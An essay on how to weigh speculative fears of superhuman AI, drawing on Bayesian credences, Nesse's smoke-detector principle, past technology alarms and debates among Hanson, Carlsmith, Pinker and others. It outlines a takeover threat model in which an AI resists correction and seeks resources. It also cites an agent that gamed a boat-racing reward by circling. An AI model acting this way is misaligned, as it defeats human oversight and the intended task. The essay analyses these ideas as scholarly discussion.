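# Whether Fear of AI Should Be Taken Seriously: How to Weigh Speculative Fears About Unknown Intelligences

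## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Some researchers, executives and ordinary citizens fear that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than humans would do great harm, up to human extinction. Others regard the idea as science fiction. The fear is speculative because this kind of harm has never happened, and the case for expecting it rests mainly on argument, analogy and early signs. It is also a fear of an unknown intelligence, meaning an agent whose values, abilities and surroundings nobody can fully observe.

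The modern version goes back to the 1960s and the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

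In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes Good and responds with an analogy. Someone who enters a dark room in an unknown building can panic about monsters, or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. The room is the future of AI, and Floridi thinks it contains only furniture. His example of the furniture is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later, after it began repeating its users' abuse.

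Nine years later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used almost the same picture for the opposite purpose. In his Berkeley speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he recalled being afraid of shapes in his childhood bedroom, then switching on the lamp and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. He said that with AI the light is on and the creatures are real, and that people who insist they are only a pile of clothes want everyone to go back to sleep.

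Floridi and Clark both recommend looking at AI systems. But the fear concerns machines that nobody has built yet, and even a careful look at present systems can only support inferences about them. The two also looked at different systems. Floridi's was a chatbot that repeated insults, while Clark's was a model that could work on software for long stretches and sometimes behaved as though it were aware of being a tool. Clark's position also matters, because he sees these systems more closely than most people can and his company gains when others believe they are powerful.

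### The fear in its main form

People may build a machine that is better than they are at nearly all intellectual work, and this may happen quickly if such machines help design their successors. Because nobody knows how to state exactly what humans want, the machine may pursue some other goal. Almost any goal would give it reason to keep running, gather resources and resist correction. A machine that could plan and persuade better than its makers would be very hard to stop, and humans could lose control of their future or die out.

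Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the reasoning into five steps, and a person can accept some and reject others. For example, someone may think that goals are hard to specify, as King Midas discovered when his food turned to gold, but doubt that machines will improve themselves quickly. None of the steps involves malice. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site, where the builders use bulldozers because they want houses, not because they hate ants.

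Other worries about AI are separate from this one. Employers may replace workers with software. Criminals may use AI to make weapons, and Swoboda and colleagues cite a system for designing medicines that researchers easily adapted to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. Biased data can produce biased decisions. Any of these may deserve more attention this year than the main fear. But their causes are better known, because cost-cutting, crime and careless design have long records, whereas the main fear requires reasoning about an agent whose aims nobody knows.

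### How much of it is still speculative

In late 2026, AI systems can do hours of skilled work on their own, but their abilities are uneven. OpenAI estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human help. These shares were up from 23% and 13% in March (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up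 its own development?*). Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). AI models' judgement lags behind their coding. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that popular forecasts greatly overstate how long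 a task AI can handle in real research.

Machines that speed up the design of their successors therefore exist, with people directing them. No one has shown that a machine exists that surpasses humans at nearly everything. Nor has anyone seen a misdirected goal lead to a permanent loss of human control, although AI agents took part in several hacking incidents in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

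This weakens a premise of Floridi's argument. Floridi wrote in 2016 that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it and people understand little about how their own brains work. Engineers have since produced much of the ability without that understanding, and Clark describes modern systems as closer to grown than made. A defender of Floridi can fairly reply that completing research tasks doesn't prove a system is "true AI", by which Floridi meant something like HAL 9000 or Data from *Star Trek*. But the fear depends only on what AI can do, and a 2016 estimate of that is a poor guide to 2026.

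### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished chances that people know from chances that they cannot measure. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, says Knight is best remembered for this distinction. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets it out together with a third, more severe kind of ignorance.

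**Risk**, in this narrow sense, means that the odds are known. The ball on a European roulette wheel lands on number 5 with probability 1/37, and a gambler can use that probability to evaluate a bet.

**Uncertainty** means unknown odds. Someone betting on a football match can list the possible results (a home win, an away win or a draw) but cannot know the probability that the star striker will pull a muscle or that a midfielder will be sent off.

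**Unawareness** means that some possibilities have not occurred to anyone involved. A family planning a picnic might consider rain and traffic but not the wasps' nest under the table. Stefánsson gives the example of solar geo-engineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which probably has important outcomes that nobody has considered. He notes that people can suspect their own unawareness, because experience with similar decisions gives them reason to expect surprises they cannot yet describe.

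The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. A patient may learn that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million people like her. Her own true chance may be unknowable, but she can sensibly act as if it were 99%, and Stefánsson counts her decision as one made under risk. In everyday speech, people use "risk" even more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common meanings of the word, of which Knight's is only one, and writers on AI routinely say "existential risk" when nobody knows the odds.

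Fear of a superhuman machine involves uncertainty and unawareness rather than risk in Knight's sense, because there is no large set of earlier cases to count. Torres, who takes the danger very seriously, says of a runaway intelligence explosion that "no one really knows" how probable it is. There is uncertainty because people can list some outcomes: the machine does what its makers want, it does not and they correct it, or it does not and they cannot. There is also unawareness because a machine much more capable than its makers might do things nobody has thought to list.

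### Credence, prior and likelihood ratio

People hold beliefs of different strengths even where they cannot know the odds. A credence is such a strength, given as a number from 0 to 1. The prior is the credence a person holds before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio measures the force of that evidence: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The rule for combining them is short when the credences take the form of odds:

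new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman wakes at night to a creak on the stairs. Burglars enter a house like hers on one night in 1,000, so her prior is 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. A burglar would make the stairs creak nine times out of ten, but the old wood also creaks on one in twenty nights without a burglar. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. Multiplying her prior odds by 18 gives new odds of 18 to 999, a credence of just under 0.018. The creak has made a burglar almost 18 times as probable as before, but the cause is still very probably the old wood.

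Her cousin lives on a street with several recent break-ins, so he has a prior of 0.02. The same creak raises his odds to 18 to 49, a credence of about 0.27. Their credences differ by a factor of fifteen, though neither has made a mistake.

Some disagreement about AI is like this, with people starting from different priors and seeing the same evidence. Some of it is about the likelihood ratio. An AI system that writes excellent software is good evidence that very capable machines are coming. But the software is about equally probable whether or not people will be able to control those machines, so its likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1 and it should not change anyone's view much. The woman in the creaking stairs example could in principle get her numbers by counting nights, but anyone who puts numbers on an unknown intelligence is relying on judgement, and should expect other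 careful people to choose different numbers.

### Four ways of taking a fear seriously

After the creak, the woman can think about whether it might be a burglar, get up and switch on the light, bolt the bedroom door, or climb out of the window. Each response takes the fear seriously, and the equivalents for AI are hearing the argument, funding research into it, taking easy precautions, and making large sacrifices. People who disagree about whether the fear "deserves to be taken seriously" often have different responses in mind. Torres grants that superintelligence may prove an over-hyped danger and asks for "thoughtful caution", while Floridi says that nobody should lose sleep over it. Someone who takes easy precautions could be following both pieces of advice.

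Hearing the argument requires hardly any evidence, but its reasoning must be coherent and no essential step can already be known to be false. It also requires attention, and some critics think even that is too much to give. They hold that talk of future catastrophe draws effort away from misinformation, lost privacy and biased systems, and that it benefits technology companies. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and question its causal claims. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that talk of extinction drove the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. Their reply weakens the general charge, but a particular parliament or newspaper could still spend too much time on one fear.

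Investigating a fear requires somewhat more justification. We must give the fear a non-negligible probability, and the result of the inquiry must be one that could change what somebody does. METR's work at Anthropic is an example, and Clark asks for more such work when he urges the public to force AI companies to publish data on whatever makes people anxious. An inquiry can be worthwhile even to someone who expects it to find nothing, as turning on the lamp was for the child. Floridi's image also supports investigation, though he treats one look as enough.

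Expected utility theory, as Stefánsson explains it, values an option by multiplying the desirability of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. On this theory, a precaution is worth taking when the credence in the harm is above a threshold. In the simplest case, where the precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a harm of size H, the threshold is C divided by H. If a burglar would do £10,000 of harm, the woman, whose credence is 0.018, should pay up to about £180 to prevent it, and her cousin, whose credence is 0.27, up to about £2,700. Both should bolt the door, which costs nothing, but only the cousin should pay £500 for a guard to come round at once. People with very different priors can therefore agree on a precaution that is cheap enough without settling who is right.

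Large sacrifices, such as giving up a useful technology for years, need much stronger support, because the sacrifice is certain and the harm is not. The credence has to clear a higher threshold, and still clear it when the prior and the likelihood ratio vary within reasonable limits, since the £500 guard is worth buying at only one of the two credences. If the harm is human extinction, H is so large that C divided by H shrinks until almost any credence above zero would justify almost any sacrifice. People do not make such sacrifices to avoid every small risk of death. Many say that no odds would induce them to stake their lives for £10, yet, as Stefánsson points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, and crossing carries a small chance of death. The threshold also assumes that someone has listed the outcomes. Under unawareness, the calculation leaves out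 whatever nobody has thought of, which may include harms that the sacrifice itself would cause.

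## Whether being afraid is evidence of danger

The woman who heard the creak was also frightened, and she could ask whether her fright is further evidence of a burglar. Many people are in a similar position with AI, unable to judge the technical arguments but aware that the idea scares them. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

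### Fear as a detector

We can treat fear as a detector, like a smoke alarm. Its hit rate is the share of real dangers that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless things that set it off. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

Suppose that 2% of strange new technologies are seriously dangerous, and that people fear 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such technologies, people fear 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 294 of the 980 harmless ones. So 18 of the 312 feared technologies, or about 5.8%, are dangerous. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same answer, since multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 98 by the likelihood ratio of 3 (90% divided by 30%) gives 6 to 98.

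The fear nearly triples the credence, from 2% to 5.8%, and that can matter in practice. A precaution that costs 4% of the harm it would prevent is worth taking at the higher credence but not at the lower one. But anyone who concludes from the fear alone that the technology is dangerous will be wrong about 94% of the time. With these numbers, calm is stronger evidence than fear. People stay calm about 688 of the 1,000 technologies, and only two of those are dangerous, so calm lowers the credence to about 0.3%.

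These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people fear harmless technologies. The answer depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the same fear would raise the credence to about 16%. With a rate of 90%, it would leave the credence at 2%. Much of the argument about fear of AI is about which of these rates is closer to the truth for things like AI.

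People can also easily count the same evidence twice. If the woman has already taken the creak into account, and her fright is only a reaction to it, the fright is not further evidence of danger. The same is true for someone who has read the case for AI risk, settled on a credence, and then notices a knot in his stomach. Fear provides further evidence when it responds to a cue that the person has not otherwise considered, as when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is getting worse before she can say why.

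Other people's fear raises the same problem. If two people became afraid independently, their fear would together give a likelihood ratio of 9. But the 46% in the YouGov survey had seen many of the same films and headlines, so the millionth frightened person adds almost no evidence beyond the first thousand.

Fears also differ in how much thought they involve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts fear of a suddenly looming object, which takes only primitive processing, with fear of losing a chess match. A strong player's dread of a position deserves some trust because she has played thousands of games and seen how they ended, but no one has that kind of experience with superhuman machines.

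### The smoke detector principle

A good alarm can be wrong most of the time. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains why in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). An impala hears something behind a bush that sounds too loud to be a mouse but might not be a lion. Running away uses 300 kilocalories. If there is a lion and the impala stays, it loses the equivalent of 300,000 on average. The impala should therefore run whenever the probability of a lion is above 300 divided by 300,000, or 1 in 1,000.

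This is the same threshold as in the burglar example, C divided by H, but evolution set it, so the impala doesn't have to calculate it. If the impala runs from noises right at the threshold, there will be no danger 999 times out of 1,000, and its alarm will still be working properly. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept false alarms from cooking so that they will be warned of a real fire. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that at first he could not believe his calculations.

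The figure of 999 applies only to noises at the threshold. The impala also runs from a roar, which usually does mean a lion, so Nesse's fuller model covers all alarms. It keeps the 1,000-to-1 ratio of harms and assumes that dangerous noises are on average two standard deviations louder than harmless ones, with some overlap. If half of all noises come from real dangers, half of the alarms are false. If only a tenth do, 89% are false, but sharper hearing that separates the two kinds of noise by four standard deviations reduces that to 65%. Nesse's general point in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) is that better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe.

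Even a well-designed alarm would mostly go off when there is no danger, so it is a mistake to dismiss a fear of AI merely because most fears of new things come to nothing. It is equally a mistake to conclude that the danger is probable because evolution must have had a good reason for the alarm, since running can be sensible even when the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000.

The principle also depends on the defence requiring little sacrifice. Nesse gives the example of towns that ban parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects these towns might be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. Giving up a useful technology resembles the loss of parking over decades much more than it resembles a short run across the savannah.

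False alarms can also make people stop listening. Animals respond less to a cue that has repeatedly proved harmless, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson worries that the public will do the same. He thinks that if many people raise the alarm about AI before the problem is acute, others will have learned to treat such warnings as scaremongering by the time it becomes acute.

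### Fear that fits and fear that helps

Philosophers of emotion distinguish between whether a fear fits its object and whether it is useful. A fear fits when its object is dangerous. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) gives the example of parents who tell a child not to fear monsters under the bed. That fear does not fit, because there are no monsters. A child's fear of a monster in the garden pond does not fit either, but it could save her life by keeping her out of the water.

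In a more artificial example, a demon will torture a man unless he fears a kitten. The threat gives him an excellent reason to fear the kitten, but the kitten is still harmless. Nye's *The Wrong Kind of Reasons* describes the view that reasons such as a demon's threat have no bearing on whether an attitude fits its object.

Many remarks about fear of AI concern whether the fear is useful. Someone may welcome it because it brings money to safety research. Hanson, in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), complains that fear has held back nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and that without such restraint "we'd have flying cars." He may be right about that, but AI could still be dangerous. Moral criticism of the fear doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous either, because a fear can be unkind or unfair to something that is in fact dangerous.

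Whether the impala's fear fits is less clear, because "dangerous" can mean two things. If it means that a lion is behind the bush, the fear usually does not fit. Some fear does fit if it means a real chance of serious harm, though blind panic would be out of proportion. Fear of AI is more like the impala's fear than the child's, because nobody can check for the danger the way one can look under a bed. The most anyone can ask is that the fear be proportionate to the chance and size of the harm.

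### Explaining the fear away

Some critics think that fear of AI is worthless as evidence because of where it comes from. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People fear AI because humans evolved to be wary of powerful agents unlike themselves.
2. AI would set off this wariness whether or not it was dangerous.
3. A feeling that would arise either way is no evidence of danger.
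4. So fear of AI gives no support to the belief that AI is dangerous.

The third premise only restates what a likelihood ratio of 1 means. The other two need evidence, and Hanson has done the most to supply it.

In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs*, also on Overcoming Bias, he says that the less familiar something is, the warier people are of it, and that powerful strangers can make their neck hairs stand up. He thinks that AI triggers this reaction, and that once the fear is strong, people stop caring how small the chance of harm is. He bases this view partly on about a dozen recorded conversations about AI risk. In his summary of them, he calls the attitude "othering", which means dividing the world into us and them, and then thinking worse of them.

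Hanson's main evidence is that opinions about AI cluster. People who expect AIs to be selfish also tend to expect them to change quickly, to coordinate well against humans and to have experiences of little moral worth. Hanson finds this puzzling unless a single attitude, othering, underlies all these opinions, though he grants that seeing differences can also cause othering. But some of the clustering has a simpler explanation. Several of these opinions are steps in the same argument, and people who find an argument convincing tend to accept all its steps.

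Hanson offers other explanations of the fear. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, another essay for Quillette, he mentions prejudice against metal minds and ignorance about what future AIs will be like. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he suggests that people dislike any vivid picture of a changed world. All of these may be partly right. But it is easy to think of causes for a belief one already rejects, and a list of possible causes does not show which ones explain a particular person's fear.

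The second premise, that the wariness does not track danger, is harder to establish. In support, Hanson argues that AIs will be our descendants and will inherit human culture, including humour, love, law and democracy. He adds that natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. But our ancestors rarely had a chance to help distant descendants, so he thinks evolution never gave us an instinct for it, and our wariness of strangers misfires on AIs. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson responds to the complaint that machines have no DNA by saying that he means "descendants" literally. In the general theory of selection, a descendant is anything that inherits a tendency from what caused it, and both genes and culture can pass on tendencies.

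Even if all of this is true, the danger people fear may still be real. A king whose son plans to poison him has good reason to be afraid, even though the son will carry on his line. An instinct that evolved to protect reproduction can correctly warn a person of danger even when their reproduction is not at risk.

Hanson makes some concessions that weaken the second premise. He accepts that wariness of difference often makes sense, because things people understand less well are harder to predict and rely on. He compares fear of AI to keeping everyone on Earth in case space settlers later attack it, which he says would be a mistake while no settlers exist. But he allows that once both groups exist, taking one's own side might make sense, and many people who fear AI expect to be alive at the same time as it. He also says that AIs and their allies could start a violent revolution in which most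 humans die, though he adds that such a revolution is possible without AI too. A commenter on the neck-hairs essay went further and said that if AIs behave like predators or parasites, people would be right to treat them as enemies.

The premise therefore looks too strong as it stands. If people would be wary of 90% of dangerous strangers and 80% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and the fear raises a 2% credence that a stranger is dangerous to about 2.2%. The fear is still evidence of danger, though very weak evidence.

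### Carlsmith's reply

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson. As Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks AIs are no more likely than humans to do these things, and concludes that the extra fear is mere partiality. Carlsmith points out that this conclusion depends on whether Hanson is right about what AIs are likely to do, and that the extra fear is reasonable if he is wrong.

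Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who, unlike most people, likes murder. It is fine to fear Bob and try to stop him. People have often mistaken harmless differences for murderous ones, and Carlsmith says we should be very wary of doing so again. But in his words, "not all fear is hatred." He adds that the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds, which would be surprising if they simply disliked silicon.

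He thinks Hanson argues too little for the claims that AIs trained to fit into a human economy would have values much like ours, and that laws and social pressure would go on protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. He has more sympathy for Hanson's claim that human values will drift a long way even without AI, and he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying to control what future minds will value.

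Carlsmith's reply shows that the charge of othering cannot settle the question by itself, because we have to know something about strangers to know that fearing them is prejudice.

### What a debunking argument can and cannot do

A successful debunking argument is a defeater that removes a reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false. Suppose a woman learns that her smoke alarm goes off whenever anyone makes toast. The alarm is then poor evidence of a fire, but she has learned nothing that makes a fire less likely than it was before the alarm sounded. If a neighbour phones to say that flames are coming out of her roof, the alarm's unreliability gives her no reason to doubt the neighbour.

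The arguments for AI risk can be judged separately from the fear of AI. For example, the claim that people do not know how to specify exactly what they want is true or false regardless of how evolution shaped our fears. Hanson accepts this in practice, because he argues against such claims separately. He says that innovation usually comes in many small steps, that competing firms test their AIs closely, and that an early catastrophe would need too many unlikely things to happen together. He also supports some modest precautions, such as making developers liable for a runaway AI. People can check claims like these against events, and the hacking incidents of 2026 count somewhat against his confidence in testing.

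Fear and argument are not always easy to separate, though. A frightened person may find a weak argument convincing because it supports her fear. If she learns that fear has affected her judgement, she should recheck the argument, or ask a calmer person to, before she relies on it again.

People can also be calm about AI for reasons unrelated to its safety. A company that makes AI may profit if the public feels safe, and an investor may not want to hear that his shares depend on something dangerous. Even people with no money at stake want the comfort of feeling safe. Hanson says people usually stay calm about alarming visions of the future because they have a simple faith that it is all science fiction and can't really happen. If someone would have this faith whether or not AI was dangerous, her calm is no evidence that AI is safe.

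The same reasoning applies to expert opinion. An article that Hanson quotes reports a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in prediction, gave 0.38%. The article suggests that people who think AI is important may be more likely to become AI experts, which would help explain the higher figure without showing that it is wrong. Hanson similarly thinks that being on the autistic spectrum probably makes him more tolerant of strange minds. He adds that this "doesn't obviously make me wrong," and a person who is afraid of AI can say the same about whatever makes them afraid.

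### Four past alarms

History might give a better idea of how often fears of new technology are right.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse, in a reaction that might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this almost certainly would not happen, because the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The Trinity test exploded the bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 without igniting the atmosphere. A report that Teller and two colleagues wrote the following year reached the same conclusion as Bethe but recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. Their caution was reasonable. In 1954 a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because American scientists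 had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

Biologists became alarmed in the 1970s, after they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the work. In 1974 he and other scientists called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of them with safeguards, including weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Researchers later put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The authorities relaxed the rules. No known epidemic has come from this work, and people with diabetes have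 used insulin from engineered bacteria since 1982.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Ehrlich compared population growth with the food supply, and no experiment could test his forecast in advance. Famines did kill many people, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than he predicted. Farmers grew new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded much more, and birth rates fell. The wider fear of overpopulation helped justify India's sterilisation campaign of the mid-1970s, in which officials sterilised about six million men in one year, many of them under pressure or by force.

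Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that any such black hole should evaporate at once, and that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the collider might stay. Physicists then looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes and still exist. The collider has run for years without producing a detectable black hole.

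### Why the record is hard to read

None of the four feared catastrophes happened, but this doesn't mean that all fears are false alarms. These are famous alarms, and a different set of fears could give a different result. They also don't show what share of real dangers people feared, because measuring that requires counting the dangers that frightened nobody. For example, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and nobody warned that they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974.

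Some alarms lead people to prevent the harm. Plant breeders developed the new wheat partly because they feared famine, so the fear helped make the forecast false. The safeguards agreed at Asilomar may have prevented accidents, although the mouse experiments suggest the danger was small anyway. Trinity and the collider are clearer cases of false alarm, because both went ahead as planned and nobody had to act to keep the atmosphere or the planet intact.

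Human extinction would leave no one to record it. Suppose that many worlds each face ten alarms about human extinction, and that each alarm has a 10% chance of being right. About 35% of the worlds survive all ten. Historians in those worlds will find ten alarms and no extinction, just as they would if there had never been any danger. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival, but anyone able to read the record will find that every past alarm about extinction was false.

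The white dwarfs helped with this problem as well. Humans would exist whether or not black holes had destroyed the white dwarfs, so their survival is evidence in a way that the Earth's survival may not be. Nobody has found comparable evidence about AI, such as a distant civilisation that built machines much more capable than itself and survived.

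## Using ourselves as the model for an unknown mind

A woman on a railway platform sees a stranger pat his pockets, stare after the departing train and swear. She knows at once that he has left something on board. She doesn't need a theory of psychology, because she can imagine doing the same and notice what she would be thinking. People use their own mind as a model for others because it is the only one they can observe directly.

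This works because humans have so much in common. The stranger has a body that gets hungry and hurts, so she can guess what he wants to avoid. He grew up among people who taught him what phones and trains are for. He also has the same kind of brain as she does. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI since the early 2000s, gives an evolutionary reason for this. A complicated mental ability needs many genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If an ability needed six genes and only a tenth of people carried each one, just one person in a million would have all six (0.1⁶). Natural selection can do little with an ability that rare, so nearly everybody has the complicated abilities that did evolve. For example, almost everyone can recognise anger, even though some people get angry more easily than others.

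Using ourselves as the model can mislead us even about other humans. In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Whether they agreed or refused, the students thought most others would make the same choice.

Using ourselves as the model is even less reliable with other species. Carlsmith describes Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting and talking to them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as though the bears were people in bear costumes. Yet a bear is a fairly close relative of ours, with a body, an evolved fear of injury and a mother who raised it. An AI system has none of these, though it may have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

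Self-awareness may help here, but the word has several meanings. Someone who knows her own motives may notice when she is attributing them to a machine. Knowing her own biases is a different and harder skill. The word can also refer to the machine's awareness of itself, which she can't determine by examining herself.

### The charge of projection

Pär Segerdahl, who edits the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University, imagines a superintelligence that threatens to blow up a city if anyone steps towards its network socket. He is struck by how much it resembles the side of us that puts itself first and thinks every problem comes from outside. He thinks people who respond by planning to enslave the machines are behaving just as blindly. He recommends the advice to know yourself, which Linnaeus gave when he first tried to define the human species.

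Critics who call fear of AI projection argue that people imagine something of themselves in a machine and then fear it. They disagree about what people are projecting.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI disaster give machines a "parochial alpha-male psychology." He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In his view, despots got their love of power from natural selection, which shaped the brains of one primate species. He argues that a machine with a different history could be brilliant and have no wish to depose anyone.

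Pinker is right about many films, and about anyone who thinks a machine would want power simply because it was clever. But the main form of the fear does not assume that a machine would enjoy power, because almost any goal would give it a reason to keep running. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* made this point and complained that Pinker had overlooked instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means.

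Pinker has a separate answer to that argument. In a passage that ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes, he says that a system which pursued paperclips and ignored everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power. This is a prediction about engineers, and its truth doesn't depend on what people project onto machines. One early case partly supports it. Clark recalls that OpenAI trained an AI agent to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could score by driving in circles, repeatedly hitting the same barrel and setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race. The engineers had unintentionally built a single-minded system, but they noticed the problem and had given the agent no power over anything that mattered. Pinker also expected AI to progress slowly enough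 for people to correct each mistake, which looks like a less safe assumption now than it did in 2015.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang sees the AI that people fear as modeled on unrestrained business. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks a technology company would behave this way if nothing stopped it. In a passage that Tim Boucher quotes on his website, Chiang says that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image."

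The blogger Scott Alexander accepts the likeness between companies and the imagined machines but explains it differently. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), he says that both are optimisation processes, which push relentlessly towards one thing. Evolution pushes towards reproduction, and politics towards winning elections. If Alexander is right, the strawberry machine resembles a ruthless company because both are processes of this kind, and the resemblance need not come from projection.

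Chiang's comparison may even help the people he criticises, since a company that poisons a river because filters are expensive is a familiar example of great harm without malice. His explanation also doesn't fit the history very well. Good made docility a condition for his ultraintelligent machine in the 1960s, long before the start-ups Chiang has in mind. Chiang is more persuasive if he means that people should worry about companies first. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports him saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. Someone could agree with that and still fear AI, because companies are building it.

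### Rao's more radical version

The writer Venkatesh Rao goes further than either of them. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, he accepts that AI poses ordinary dangers, such as killer drones, faulty medical diagnoses and trading programs that lose billions, but he rejects any special fear of AI as a superior being. He thinks this fear comes from "hyperanthropomorphic projection", in which people take traits they believe they have, such as consciousness, intention and general intelligence, and imagine a machine with super versions of them.

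Rao objects that nobody has defined these traits well enough to say what more of them would be. Looking further ahead doesn't show that a machine has more of a single quality called intelligence. A chess player may think two moves ahead and a machine thirty, but a printed bus timetable is, in a sense, a thousand moves ahead. Rao says that a super version of a mind makes sense only if there is a mind to begin with, which for him means that there is something it is like to be the machine, as there is presumably something it is like to be a bat. He is willing to suppose that a computer could have such experience, perhaps at the level of a salamander, but he denies that systems like GPT-3 have it, because they learned from a heap of internet text and never had a body or a place in the world. He compares planning for superintelligence to sailing with spells against dragons when the real dangers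 are storms and sharks.

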